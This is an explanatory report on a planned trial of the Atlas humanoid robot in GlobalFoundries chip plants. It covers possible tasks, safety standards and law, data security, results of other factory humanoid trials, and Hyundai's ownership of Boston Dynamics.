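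A storeroom or a workshop away from production looks like a better starting point than either. Atlas could sort spare parts there, much as it sorts car parts in Georgia, and practise with valves and fittings on a disused pump. Fermilab's team similarly relies on training, mock-ups and trial assemblies for its adjustable tools. Atlas could then carry parts along a wide route in the sub-fab, which would test it in a working plant without letting it touch gas lines or wafers.

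### Does the robot need a human shape?

GlobalFoundries could also give these jobs to other machines, some of which already work in chip plants.

| Machine | Advantages in a fab | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead hoist | Moves large numbers of pods without using floor space | Needs a suitable ceiling and load ports; handles standard carriers only |
| Fixed arm | Precise; easy to enclose | Reaches only the equipment around it |
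| Wheeled robot with an arm | Serves several machines; stands still without power | Can't use stairs; needs room for its base |
| Spot with an arm | Climbs stairs; GlobalFoundries already knows the robot | Low body and only one arm |
| Humanoid | Two hands at human height; can use stairs and human controls | Can fall; Atlas itself has not yet done regular factory work |

Wheeled robots with arms are the humanoid's closest competitor. OMRON's *transportation system back end* describes one that carries wafer pods and loads and unloads machines in the later stages of chip production. BEC sells a mobile robot called FABMOVER for existing and new plants. These machines are designed for the job, but both descriptions come from sellers and don't include error rates. *Human-Supervised Semi-Autonomous Mobile Manipulators for Safely and Efficiently Executing Machine Tending Tasks* (2020) explains the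 appeal of a mobile arm for small production runs, where large automated systems are often too expensive and inflexible. In that design, a person sets the goal and the robot plans how to move its base and arm.

The usual argument for humanoids is that factories are designed for people. Nik Noel, who heads marketing at Boston Dynamics, says that "the world is built around humans", and *From Production Logistics to Smart Manufacturing* points to the buttons, touch screens, levers and staircases in traditional factories. This could matter in an old fab because, according to BEC, existing machines with proprietary software are often hard to connect to automated systems. A robot that could read a machine's screen and press its buttons would avoid some of the work of connecting it, although a direct software connection would be more reliable where one is possible.

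A humanoid could also do several jobs that are each too small to justify a dedicated machine. A machine built only for a job that takes 20 minutes a day would be idle almost 99% of the time. A humanoid that could do 20 such jobs would have nearly seven hours of work a day. But if each job took two weeks of training, GlobalFoundries would need 40 weeks to teach the robot all 20.

The argument is stronger for human-like hands than for legs. Most fab floors are flat, and wheels are simpler than legs on a flat floor. A wheeled base can carry a heavier battery, uses no energy to balance and stays upright when someone presses the emergency stop. A wheeled robot with two arms, hands like Atlas's and a column that raises the arms to the height of a load port could do most of the candidate jobs.

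Stairs are the clearest reason to prefer legs, but a wheeled robot could use the lifts that carry pumps and other heavy equipment between a fab's floors. A robot would still need legs where it must step over a pipe, climb onto a platform or squeeze through a gap too narrow for a stable wheeled base. GlobalFoundries could survey the places where technicians now do manual work to find out how many a wheeled robot can't reach.

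## Which safety and security rules would the Atlas trial have to meet?

GlobalFoundries has a legal duty to protect its workers wherever it tests Atlas. But ISO, the international standards body, has not yet published a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance, so the companies will have to work out many of the safety conditions themselves. 최 reports that this is one purpose of the trial. The companies also need to agree on what happens to the pictures Atlas takes inside plants that hold other companies' secrets.

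### Why an emergency stop can make Atlas fall

A conventional robot arm is bolted to the floor. An emergency stop cuts power to its motors and brakes lock its joints, so the arm stays where it is. Atlas needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall. Assuming its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 706 joules (90 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m). A 30 kg load falling from 1.2 metres would add about 350 joules.

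A person standing next to Atlas would have little time to react if it fell. An object in free fall drops 0.8 metres in 0.4 seconds, although joint friction would slow a collapsing robot somewhat. If the legs stayed stiff, Atlas would topple more slowly at first, but its head would hit the floor at about 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h).

Engineers can avoid some of this danger by having the robot sit or kneel before the power is cut. A "category 0" stop cuts the power immediately, while a "category 1" stop first brings the machine to a controlled halt, which could give a humanoid time to lower itself. If Atlas lowered its centre of mass by 40 centimetres before the power went off, it would halve the energy of the remaining fall. But this requires working motors and balance software, so it doesn't help if either has failed.

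Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes this problem in an early version of Digit, a rival humanoid. The robot relied on an external safety controller and fell if it lost contact with that controller. Agility then put a safety computer on board, which can override the main control system and bring Digit to a controlled stop if the connection fails. Agility still kept its deployed robots behind barriers. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, calls stability the critical bottleneck for humanoid standards and the area that most urgently needs performance measures and safety tests.

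### The missing standard

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation from design to disposal. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the new Part 1 has clearer requirements for functional safety, meaning that functions such as an emergency stop must work reliably. It also adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety, and incorporates rules for robots that share a workspace with people. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the United States adopts the standard as R15.06.

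ISO 10218 helps assess what Atlas does with its arms, but it does not cover the risks of walking. Part 2 also excludes explosive environments and dangerous loads such as acids (ISO, 2025). The standards for driverless trucks and service robots do not fill the gap on walking. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the first excludes balancing robots and the second does not apply to industrial sites.

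ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO defines its subject as industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes four-legged robots, so the standard would apply to Spot as well as Atlas.

By June 2026, ISO 25785-1 had reached the committee draft stage, at which national experts comment on the text. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarised a guide that checked five ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots. None had been published, and the guide gave no publication date for ISO 25785-1. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a components maker that takes part in the standards work, describes a three-year timeline from July 2025. On that schedule, the standard would appear around mid-2028, more than a year after GlobalFoundries plans to start testing.

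The draft also would not cover some of the work a fab might want a humanoid to do. It excludes corrosive or potentially explosive environments and loads such as acids, so it probably would not cover changing many gas cylinders and chemical containers. It also excludes robots that rely solely on a human operator to control their speed and direction. Atlas can walk autonomously, so the draft probably covers it, but it is less clear whether the draft would cover a trial that relies entirely on teleoperation. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on how to integrate such robots into a workplace.

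GlobalFoundries has used Spot for more than four years without such a standard, so the lack of one needn't prevent a trial of Atlas. But Spot is much less hazardous. It weighs about 33 kg, and if its body fell 40 centimetres, it would release roughly 130 joules, less than a fifth of the figure for Atlas.

### Protections available now

Boston Dynamics has published only a general description of Atlas's safety system. The table compares the usual protections with those described in Atlas's launch announcement and specification sheet.

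| Protection | Purpose | Boston Dynamics' information on Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Fence or closed aisle | Keeps people away from moving arms and falls | Atlas can work without a fence; a customer could still install one |
| Detecting people, then slowing or stopping | Stops the movement before someone gets too close | Detects people and vehicles; pauses when a person comes within a certain radius, but no figure for the radius |
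| Controlled sitting or crouching | Lowers the body before the power goes off | No mention |
| Limits on speed and force | Make contact less harmful | No limits given; padding and few places where a hand could get caught |

The pause that Boston Dynamics describes protects people from Atlas's arms better than from a fall, because the robot must keep balancing while it stands still. Agility went further with Digit 5, unveiled in September. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Digit 5 can avoid people, stop or sit down when they approach, though his example comes from a promotional video.

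Engineers can calculate how early the robot has to detect a person:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + safety margin

They commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If Atlas walked at 1 metre per second, reacted in 0.3 seconds and took another 0.7 seconds and 0.35 metres to stop, it would need to keep about 2.3 metres from a person, plus a margin for measurement errors. If it instead took two seconds after reacting to stop and sit, and had to be seated before the person came within 1.9 metres (its own height), the distance would rise to about 6.2 metres.

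Atlas has cameras all round, but a technician hidden by a row of pumps in a sub-fab could step out two metres away, too close for the robot to sit down in time. GlobalFoundries could make Atlas walk slowly near corners or close the aisle while it works. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to work outside fences within 18 months, although the standards are far from ready. He warns that rare and confusing situations decide whether a robot is safe, and a half-hidden technician would be one of these.

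A speed limit reduces the force of a collision. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, recommend at most 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). These standards don't bind GlobalFoundries at the four sites, but they are a useful comparison. A 90 kg robot moving at 1 metre per second has 45 joules of energy from its forward motion, and at half that speed it has 11. A low speed limit therefore makes a bump much less dangerous, but the main problem is a fall, which would still involve 706 joules.

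Limits on contact force are also changing. *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists a new document, ISO 15066-1, on how much contact with a machine the human body can withstand. Work on it began in June 2025.

For a first test, a fenced area is the most dependable protection. The fence would have to be too far away for Atlas to fall on it, or strong enough to stop the robot if it did. A plastic chain can mark the area as off limits but won't stop a falling 90 kg robot.

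### The law at the possible sites

The host fab for Atlas is still unknown, and the four Spot sites fall under three quite different legal systems.

| Place | Main safety law | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Burlington and Malta, US | Occupational Safety and Health Act | The employer protects workers from recognised serious hazards |
| Dresden, Germany | EU Machinery Regulation and German workplace law | The manufacturer shows that the machine is safe; the employer assesses its use |
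| Singapore | Workplace Safety and Health Act | The employer reduces risks as far as is reasonably practicable |

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard for robots. It relies on the employer's general duty and on broader rules, such as those for guarding machines. Vermont enforces its own state programme, while federal OSHA covers private employers in New York. Inspectors can use voluntary standards as evidence that an industry knows about a hazard and how to reduce it.

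OSHA's lockout rule requires technicians to isolate a machine's energy before they service it. With Atlas, that means removing the battery and supporting the robot, since gravity can still move its limbs.

A newer American standard, R15.08-3, is for companies that use mobile robots in daily operations, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). Earlier parts of the series cover the robot and its integration into a system. Agility says industry experts are also writing a technical report, R15.108, for balancing robots.

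The rules for a trial in Dresden would depend on its date, because the EU Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive from 20 January 2027. INRS (2025), the French workplace safety institute, lists requirements for cybersecurity and autonomous mobile machines among the regulation's changes. The regulation exempts machines built for research and used temporarily in laboratories, but a working fab would probably not qualify as a laboratory.

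The manufacturer has to assess the risks and declare that the machine conforms. This is easier if it follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised, because the authorities then presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers can generally prove conformity in other ways, so The Robot Report's *Are suppliers ready for new robot safety standards?* (2026) goes too far in describing ISO 10218:2025 as mandatory for such machines. Without a finished standard for walking robots, Boston Dynamics would have to make more of the case for conformity itself. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that a European version of ISO 25785-1 is planned.

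The regulation also requires an outside body to assess some machines whose safety functions use self-evolving machine learning. This rule could apply if Atlas uses a model that keeps learning after delivery to detect people. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that stays fixed between software updates.

Singapore requires employers to assess the risks of each work activity before it starts. They should remove a hazard if they reasonably can, and prefer physical safeguards to instructions or protective clothing. A fence or an automatic stop would therefore rank above a sign telling technicians to keep their distance.

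On paper, Dresden looks like the most demanding place for a first trial. Burlington has a practical advantage because it is a few hours' drive from Boston Dynamics' engineers.

### Guidelines from the chip industry

Chipmakers also use safety guidelines from SEMI, an industry association. These are voluntary, but a chipmaker can make them binding by writing them into a purchase contract. SEMI S2 covers the safety of equipment that makes or tests chips, S8 ergonomics, and S17 driverless transport vehicles.

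None of these rules fits Atlas perfectly. S2, the usual basis for approving a machine that processes wafers, calls for an emergency-off control that puts the machine into a safe state. For most equipment, that means removing hazardous power, but Atlas would have to sit down first. If the robot only carried spare parts, S17 would probably be a closer match, but the carts it covers, unlike Atlas, stay upright when they lose power.

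GlobalFoundries would also have to consider the machines that Atlas touches. Many have interlocks, switches that stop the machine when someone opens a panel. A humanoid strong enough to open a panel must not be able to bypass an interlock. In addition to these safety requirements, Atlas would have to meet limits on particles near wafers.

### A robot that carries cameras

GlobalFoundries makes chips for many customers, some of whom compete with each other. A picture of a machine's screen could reveal a process setting, and a label on a wafer carrier could identify a customer. Pictures and maps of a whole site could show which equipment the company uses and how it arranges production. A single camera taking ten pictures per second would take 288,000 in an eight-hour shift.

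The US government treats this kind of data collection as a security matter. In July, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of technologies that pose an unacceptable risk, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026). The measure covers humanoids and four-legged robots that can record detailed information about their surroundings, and new models can't get the authorisation they generally need for sale in the United States. The restriction should not affect Atlas, which Boston Dynamics labels as made in the USA, although American-made robots record just as much information.

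Customers can run Boston Dynamics' Orbit software in the cloud, on their own premises or as a virtual machine. The companies have not said which option GlobalFoundries uses. On-site storage would give the chipmaker more control but would not settle what happens to training data. Boston Dynamics would have good reason to want the camera images from recorded demonstrations to improve its models. When it announced the production robot, the company did not specify whether Google DeepMind would receive data from customers' plants.

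Who can see Atlas's data can matter as much as where it is stored. GlobalFoundries makes chips for the US military, and US export rules can treat showing controlled technical data to a foreign national as an export, even inside the country. A trainer who watches through Atlas's cameras from another office might therefore need the same clearance as a visitor to the fab.

Boston Dynamics says Orbit has SOC 2 Type II certification, single sign-on and detailed user permissions. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an outside auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. The certification is useful evidence about how the company manages data, but it doesn't prove that a particular robot has no security flaws.

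In 2025, security researchers showed that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of several robots from the Chinese maker Unitree, and that one compromised robot could infect others nearby. Researchers at the security company Alias Robotics also found that Unitree's G1 humanoid regularly sent information about itself to outside servers without telling its user. Atlas may not share these weaknesses, but GlobalFoundries should test for them.

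A hacked humanoid could also injure someone, which is why the EU regulation treats cybersecurity as part of machine safety. The standard meant to support that requirement, prEN 50742, was still a draft when INRS described it, and its developers hoped to finish it by January 2027. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity and standards.

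SEMI E187, an existing cybersecurity specification for chipmaking equipment, covers operating systems, networks, malware protection and monitoring. GlobalFoundries could apply it to Atlas and put the robot on a separate network with no route to the machines that process wafers. It could also block remote access except during agreed sessions, accept only software updates with a valid digital signature, and blur screens and labels in pictures before they leave the site. The robot's stop function should work without the network, so that neither an attacker nor a lost connection can disable it.

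Some of these measures would slow the trial down. If Atlas drops a part and Boston Dynamics' engineers can't see its camera images, they will take longer to correct the mistake. Testing in a storeroom or on a disused pump would reduce this problem, because GlobalFoundries could share most of the images without exposing a customer's process.

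## How have other factory trials of humanoids turned out?

Humanoids from other makers have already worked in a car plant, a warehouse and at least one chip plant. The public results give a lot of detail on how much the robots moved but very little on how fast they worked or how often a person had to help. An asterisk in the table marks a figure that comes only from the robot's maker.

| | Figure 02 at BMW | Digit at GXO | Walker robots in Chinese plants | RoBee at STMicroelectronics |
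|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Car plant, South Carolina | Warehouse, Georgia (US) | BYD, Foxconn, SANY RE and others | Chip packaging and test plant, Malta |
| Task | Loading sheet metal for welding | Moving plastic containers | Sorting bolts, moving trays, supplying parts | Cleaning hot machine parts |
| Robots | One at a time in early 2025 | Not specified | Unclear for each plant | One at first |
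| Duration | 10 or 11 months | Paid work since June 2024 | Varies | Since December 2025 or earlier |
| Output | More than 90,000 parts | More than 100,000 containers* | Unclear | Unclear |
| Speed | Target of 84 seconds a load* | Unclear | At most half as efficient as people* | Unclear |
| Interventions | Target of none per shift* | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| What followed | New model, different task | Paid work after a pilot | Further orders | Reported plan for over 100 robots |

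### Sheet metal at BMW

The best-documented trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure AI, a Californian start-up, first tested its Figure 02 humanoid there for several weeks in 2024, according to BMW Group, and returned for a longer deployment in 2025. The robot took metal parts from a rack and set them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them together. It had to place each part within 5 millimetres of its target position.

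Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time in 11 months, with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. If one robot worked at a time, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 weeks of daily work. That is about half of the deployment, which fits the company's reference to six months of daily running.

The totals also give a rough estimate of the robot's speed. A full load was three parts, so 90,000 parts make 30,000 loads, or about one for each car. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one load every 150 seconds, while the job required one every 84 seconds. Figure 02 may have been slow or spent much of its running time waiting for the line. A measured cycle time would show which, but Figure AI published only its targets for cycle time, accuracy (more than 99% of loads placed correctly in each shift) and interventions (zero).

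BMW Group, the customer, endorses the main totals by repeating them in its announcement of a second humanoid project, in Leipzig. BMW also says that the move from laboratory to production went faster than expected and that the trial showed "measurable added value", but it doesn't give the measurement.

Figure AI is more open about what broke. The forearm failed most often because it packs three degrees of freedom and electronics into a small space that also has to handle a good deal of heat. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. Boston Dynamics faces a similar problem with Atlas's hands, and a few months of daily work seem to reveal such weaknesses better than a demonstration.

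Fortune (2025) found that Figure AI had earlier overstated its project with BMW. In February 2025, the company's founder, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesman told the magazine that a single robot was practising with parts outside production hours. That robot moved to live production around March, still doing the same limited job. Adcock and Figure AI did not answer Fortune's questions, and BMW declined to comment on the difference between the two accounts.

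### Containers in a warehouse

Digit, the humanoid from Agility Robotics, has the longest record of paid work among these robots. It moves plastic containers called totes at a warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Robotics and Automation News (2025) lists its tasks as lifting totes on and off mobile robots, loading conveyors and stacking containers.

Digit began with a proof-of-concept pilot in late 2023, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *GXO Logistics lays claim to an industry first*. Agility Robotics' *Digit Deployed at GXO in Historic Humanoid RAAS Agreement* dates the start of commercial work to 5 June 2024. Under a robots-as-a-service (RaaS) agreement, the customer pays to use the robots instead of buying them. Modern Materials Handling's *GXO signs multi-year agreement for use of humanoid robots from Agility Robotics* reports that the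 contract runs for several years and that Agility's chief executive at the time stressed that the robots were "generating revenue".

By November 2025, the robots had moved more than 100,000 totes, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment*. If the count started in June 2024 and the robots worked five days a week, together they averaged about 260 totes a day, or one every 110 seconds in an eight-hour shift. If two robots shared the work, each would have moved one roughly every four minutes. A person could easily work faster, though the average includes the early months and any days when the robots were idle.

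The payments are better evidence than the total because GXO, as a customer, has its own costs to watch, and it signed a multi-year contract after seeing a pilot. But a company may pay for a few robots to learn about a new technology, so the contract doesn't prove that Digit costs less per tote than a worker.

### UBTECH's robots in Chinese plants

The Chinese company UBTECH has placed its Walker humanoids with many more manufacturers. UBTECH describes Walker S2 sorting bolts, putting them on conveyors and carrying full trays to storage racks at SANY RE, which makes wind power equipment. An earlier model, Walker S1, has worked with driverless vehicles to handle materials at the carmaker BYD. These accounts of what the robots can do come from UBTECH, and they don't show how much of this work the robots do every day.

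UBTECH, however, has published an efficiency figure for its robot, which its rivals have not. According to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, the company said in January 2026 that Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker. The figure comes only from UBTECH, but it is probably not too low, because a company has little reason to understate its own product's performance. MERICS concludes that humanoids are still in an early prototype phase.

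A robot half as efficient as a person could still be worth having. If it worked 20 hours a day and changed its own batteries, it would do as much as a person does in ten hours. At 30% efficiency, it would do only six hours' worth. The calculation also assumes that nobody has to stay nearby at night to help it.

Orders for humanoids don't show how well the robots work in factories. One of UBTECH's largest orders in 2025 was worth 159 million yuan, according to *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Enters Mass Production and Delivery*, but it was for a data collection centre in the city of Zigong. Robots at such a centre produce recordings for training other robots, so the order is weak evidence that a factory can use them. The aircraft maker Airbus has also bought UBTECH's Walker S2 robots, and describes its project as early concept testing.

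### Why output alone misleads

Two robots can move the same number of parts but differ greatly in value. Suppose each handles 600 parts in a ten-hour shift, and a worker would need 20 seconds per part. Robot A stops and needs help twice in the shift, while Robot B does so 40 times. Each stop takes five minutes of a technician's time.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Parts handled | 600 | 600 |
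| Human work replaced | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Stops | 2 | 40 |
| Human help needed | 10 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Labour saved | 190 minutes | None |

The general formula is:

labour saved = (parts handled × human time per part) − (interventions × human time per intervention)

Both makers could truthfully announce the same 600 parts a day. Robot B would be worse than it looks in the table. It stops every 15 minutes on average, so the technician could hardly do other work between stops, and technicians usually cost more than the people who load parts.

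The same reasoning applies to BMW. Figure AI gives 37 seconds as the time allowed for the loading itself. If a worker needed that long, the robot's 30,000 loads replaced about 308 hours of work. An engineer who watched the robot for all of its 1,250 hours would have worked about four times as many hours as it saved. Neither company has said whether anyone did. Close supervision would be normal in a trial, whose main purpose is to learn, but the 90,000 parts would then measure experience gained rather than labour saved.

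An outsider needs both numbers, but the published totals from these trials cover only output. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports a similar doubt among experts, who warn that humanoids may not bring the efficiency gains their supporters promise. Adcock answered in a June BMW release that the Spartanburg deployment had proved humanoids were "no longer lab experiments". That is fair, but being used in a factory doesn't show that they are efficient.

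### How the trials ended

Only Digit's pilot clearly led to paid, continuing work, and the latest figures for it are from November 2025. RoBee, the Italian-made robot at STMicroelectronics, is probably a second case, since the chipmaker signed a supply agreement and the robot was reportedly still working there in December 2026.

Figure AI retired Figure 02, the robot used at BMW, and took it back to headquarters. The BMW project moved to another job. In June 2026, Torka announced in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that Figure 03 would sort parts into assembly order, which Atlas is also learning to do in Georgia. The parts arrive loose in large containers, and the robot puts them on a trolley for a driverless vehicle to collect.

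The new task is harder in one respect, because the parts may have shifted on the way and the robot has to adjust its hands and feet as it reaches for them. But the timing is less strict, because a sorted trolley can wait a few minutes, unlike a welding line. According to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, Figure 03 runs for four to five hours on a charge, and a second robot can take over while the first recharges. BMW told the magazine it was focusing on validating the application and gaining experience, and gave no target for the number of robots. The work at Spartanburg was still a test more than two years after BMW and Figure AI announced their agreement in January 2024.

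BMW has also tried a different design in Germany. Its Leipzig plant first tested AEON, a wheeled humanoid from the technology company Hexagon, in December 2025. BMW planned further tests from April 2026 and a pilot from the summer, in battery assembly and component production. Before a pilot, BMW assesses a robot on paper, tries it on real tasks in the maker's laboratory and then runs a first test in the plant. GlobalFoundries' stated aims for Atlas correspond to these steps.

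The time from a first test to useful work has varied. Digit went from a pilot to a paid contract in about half a year, handling standard containers in a warehouse. Figure AI took about 14 months to go from its agreement with BMW to live production. GlobalFoundries has not chosen a task for Atlas, so neither period is a good forecast.

Other trials may have ended without any announcement, since a company that returns a robot has little reason to publicise it and the robot's supplier has even less. The trials with published totals are therefore probably among the more successful ones.

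### Is GlobalFoundries the first chipmaker to test a humanoid?

The planned Atlas trial would not be the first use of any humanoid at any chip plant, a broad claim that 최 attributes to the company. STMicroelectronics, a large European chipmaker, had a humanoid at work almost a year before GlobalFoundries' announcement.

Oversonic Robotics (2025), an Italian robot maker, announced on 22 December 2025 that it would supply its RoBee humanoids to several STMicroelectronics plants. The first was already in the chipmaker's packaging and test plant in Malta (the country, not the town in New York State where GlobalFoundries has a fab). Oversonic claimed that no chip company had previously integrated "cognitive" humanoids into its factory operations.

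Amadore reports in *StMicroelectronics brings humanoids to chip factories* that the robot, RoBee, uses hazardous chemicals to clean machine parts that are still hot, a job for which workers have to wear heavy protective clothing. Fabio Gualandris, who heads manufacturing at STMicroelectronics, says the company chose RoBee mainly for work that operators would not do willingly. The company was also worried about security and considered several suppliers, including Asian ones, before choosing Oversonic.

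STMicroelectronics reportedly plans to have more than 100 humanoids by the end of 2027. Amadore puts the price of an industrial model at below €70,000 to €80,000 once production is established, so 100 would cost at most about €8 million. A large chipmaker can afford that even if the benefits are uncertain. STMicroelectronics also bought a stake in the robot maker in June, according to Oversonic Robotics' *STMicroelectronics, Fondazione ENEA Tech Biomedical and SpotInvest acquire a stake* (2026), and it hopes to sell chips for humanoids. Like Hyundai, it is a customer with a financial interest in the robots' success.

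A narrower version of GlobalFoundries' claim could still be true, because RoBee differs from Atlas in two ways. First, it has no legs. Oversonic Robotics' *RoBee R* describes two arms on a mobile base, and Christa (2026), in *Warum ein Humanoider für die Halbleiterfertigung ein Gesicht hat*, confirms that the maker uses wheels. Second, it works in packaging and testing, the stages after wafer fabrication, when a plant cuts up finished wafers, encloses the chips and checks that they work. The chips are less exposed to dust at these stages than during fabrication.

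The American chipmaker Texas Instruments has bought UBTECH's Walker S2, a humanoid that walks on two legs. Dallas Innovates' *Texas Instruments To Deploy Humanoid Robots on Its Chip Production Lines*, citing Chinese media, reports that the company plans to use the robots in production. Shenzhen Government Online dates the partnership to 2025. The reports don't establish whether the robots have started work, or whether "production lines" means wafer fabrication or packaging.

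| Chipmaker | Humanoid | Legs or wheels | Type of work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics | RoBee | Wheels | Packaging and testing | At work |
| Texas Instruments | Walker S2 | Legs | Unclear | Bought; no known results |
| GlobalFoundries | Atlas | Legs | Not announced | Tests planned from early 2027 |

GlobalFoundries could still become the first to test a walking humanoid in a wafer fab. It would have to use Atlas in the fab itself, not in a storeroom beside it, and no other chipmaker, including Texas Instruments, Samsung, TSMC and Intel, could have run such a test before 2027.

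## What do the companies stand to gain, and what could change for workers?

GlobalFoundries could become Boston Dynamics' first Atlas buyer outside the car industry. GlobalFoundries hopes to have fewer breakdowns and to sell chips to robot makers. So far, its workers have seen only Spot, which takes over inspection rounds. The dispute over Atlas's effect on jobs has been at Hyundai.

### Why an outside customer matters

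Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics and plans to use most of the Atlas robots it makes. Sales to an owner bring in money but are weak evidence of demand, because Hyundai can set the price and may accept a robot that another buyer would return. GlobalFoundries has less reason to tolerate a robot's shortcomings. If it ordered Atlas after the trial, Boston Dynamics could show other manufacturers and future shareholders that a company outside Hyundai thought the robot was worth paying for.

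Boston Dynamics already has such customers for its other robots. According to a summary on its *Media Coverage* page, the logistics company DHL signed up for more than 1,000 additional Stretch robots. Boston Dynamics has no comparable deal for Atlas.

### SoftBank's exit and the price it received

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, sold 80% of Boston Dynamics to Hyundai under an agreement signed in 2020. The agreement included a put option, which let SoftBank sell its remaining shares to Hyundai if Boston Dynamics did not list on a US stock exchange. By 2026, new investment by Hyundai had reduced SoftBank's share to 9.65%. Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*, reports that SoftBank used the option in July, shortly before it was due to expire.

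The sale has closed, according to *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (Byun, 2026), which cites a regulatory filing by the group's logistics company, Hyundai Glovis. The filing was made on 17 November, the day of the GlobalFoundries announcement. Hyundai companies now own about three-quarters of Boston Dynamics, and the group's executive chair, Chung Euisun, personally owns about a quarter.

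Stanciuc (2026), in *Hyundai to buy SoftBank's last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m*, takes the price from a newspaper report. It implies a value for the whole company of:

$325 million ÷ 0.0965 ≈ $3.4 billion

Hyundai Glovis's own purchase gives a similar result. It paid $34.8 million for 1.08 percentage points, which implies about $3.2 billion.

Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect*, gives a market estimate of about 30 trillion won ($20 billion) for Boston Dynamics, six times the value implied by the sale. Nam reports that some securities firms value the company at up to 100 trillion won.

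SoftBank may have had little choice but to sell for a sixth of the market estimate. 양 (2026), in *日 소뱅 보유 보스턴다이내믹스 9% 잔여지분 향방 주목*, reports that the original deal also gave Hyundai a call option, the right to buy SoftBank's shares if no listing took place in time. If both options had the same price and Boston Dynamics had become worth far more than that price, Hyundai would have used its call option, and SoftBank would have received the same amount whether or not it chose to sell. The companies have not published the terms, so it is unclear whether the options worked this way.

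SoftBank may also have wanted the money sooner. 양 describes SoftBank as selling other holdings to concentrate on OpenAI. A small stake in an unlisted company is hard to sell to anyone else, which lowers the price an owner will accept.

The $3.4 billion is therefore a real price, but Boston Dynamics may be able to fetch much more in an open sale. The higher figures are forecasts that depend on Atlas selling in large numbers. Byun says profitability is still a hurdle for Hyundai.

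### Plans for a stock-market listing

Lee reports that the market expects Boston Dynamics to list on the Nasdaq around 2028, when Hyundai plans to start using Atlas in production. Hyundai has not announced a listing, and told Nam that "nothing has been determined". Nam adds that investors don't expect one soon, since SoftBank would probably have kept its shares if a listing were close.

Chung has a personal interest in the outcome. Edaily's *보스턴다이나믹스 완전 자회사화…정의선 두 가지 셈법* (2026) links full ownership of Boston Dynamics to his plans to take control of the Hyundai group from his father's generation. If Boston Dynamics were valued at 30 trillion won, his quarter of the company would be worth about 7.5 trillion won ($5 billion), compared with roughly $0.8 billion at the price SoftBank received. A successful trial at GlobalFoundries could help justify the higher figure.

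### Orders, plans and hopes for Atlas

When Boston Dynamics presented the production Atlas in January, it said it had committed all 2026 deployments to Hyundai's training centre in Georgia and to Google DeepMind. Stanciuc writes that Hyundai would get all the early output, but the company's own statement is the better source. Boston Dynamics also planned to add customers in early 2027, when the GlobalFoundries trial is due to begin.

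The larger numbers are plans:

| Recipient | Robots | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai's training centre and Google DeepMind | All Atlas deployments in 2026; number not given | Committed |
| GlobalFoundries | Number of Atlas robots not given | Trial planned; no order reported |
| Hyundai and Kia factories | 25,000 Atlas | Plan; no order reported |
| Other buyers | 5,000 Atlas | Production plan; no buyers named |

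Pearl reports the last two figures from a presentation to investors in May, which set a goal of making 30,000 humanoids by 2028. Hyundai had already said in April 2025 that it would buy "tens of thousands" of robots, including Spot, in the next few years, according to Robotics 24/7's *Hyundai to deploy Boston Dynamics humanoids, quadrupeds* (2025). The article gives no contract or delivery dates.

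Reports differ on what the planned factory would make. Byun describes a capacity of 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2028. In The Investor's *Nonunion workforce and rising employment temper US concerns over 2028 robot rollout*, the same reporter says the figure covers the group's whole range of robots. Capacity is only the number of robots a factory could make, and Hyundai would still need useful work for them. It plans to begin in 2028 with sorting parts at one plant, the Metaplant, which has 1,623 direct production workers. Putting 25,000 robots there would mean about 15 per worker, so Hyundai would have to spread them over many factories.

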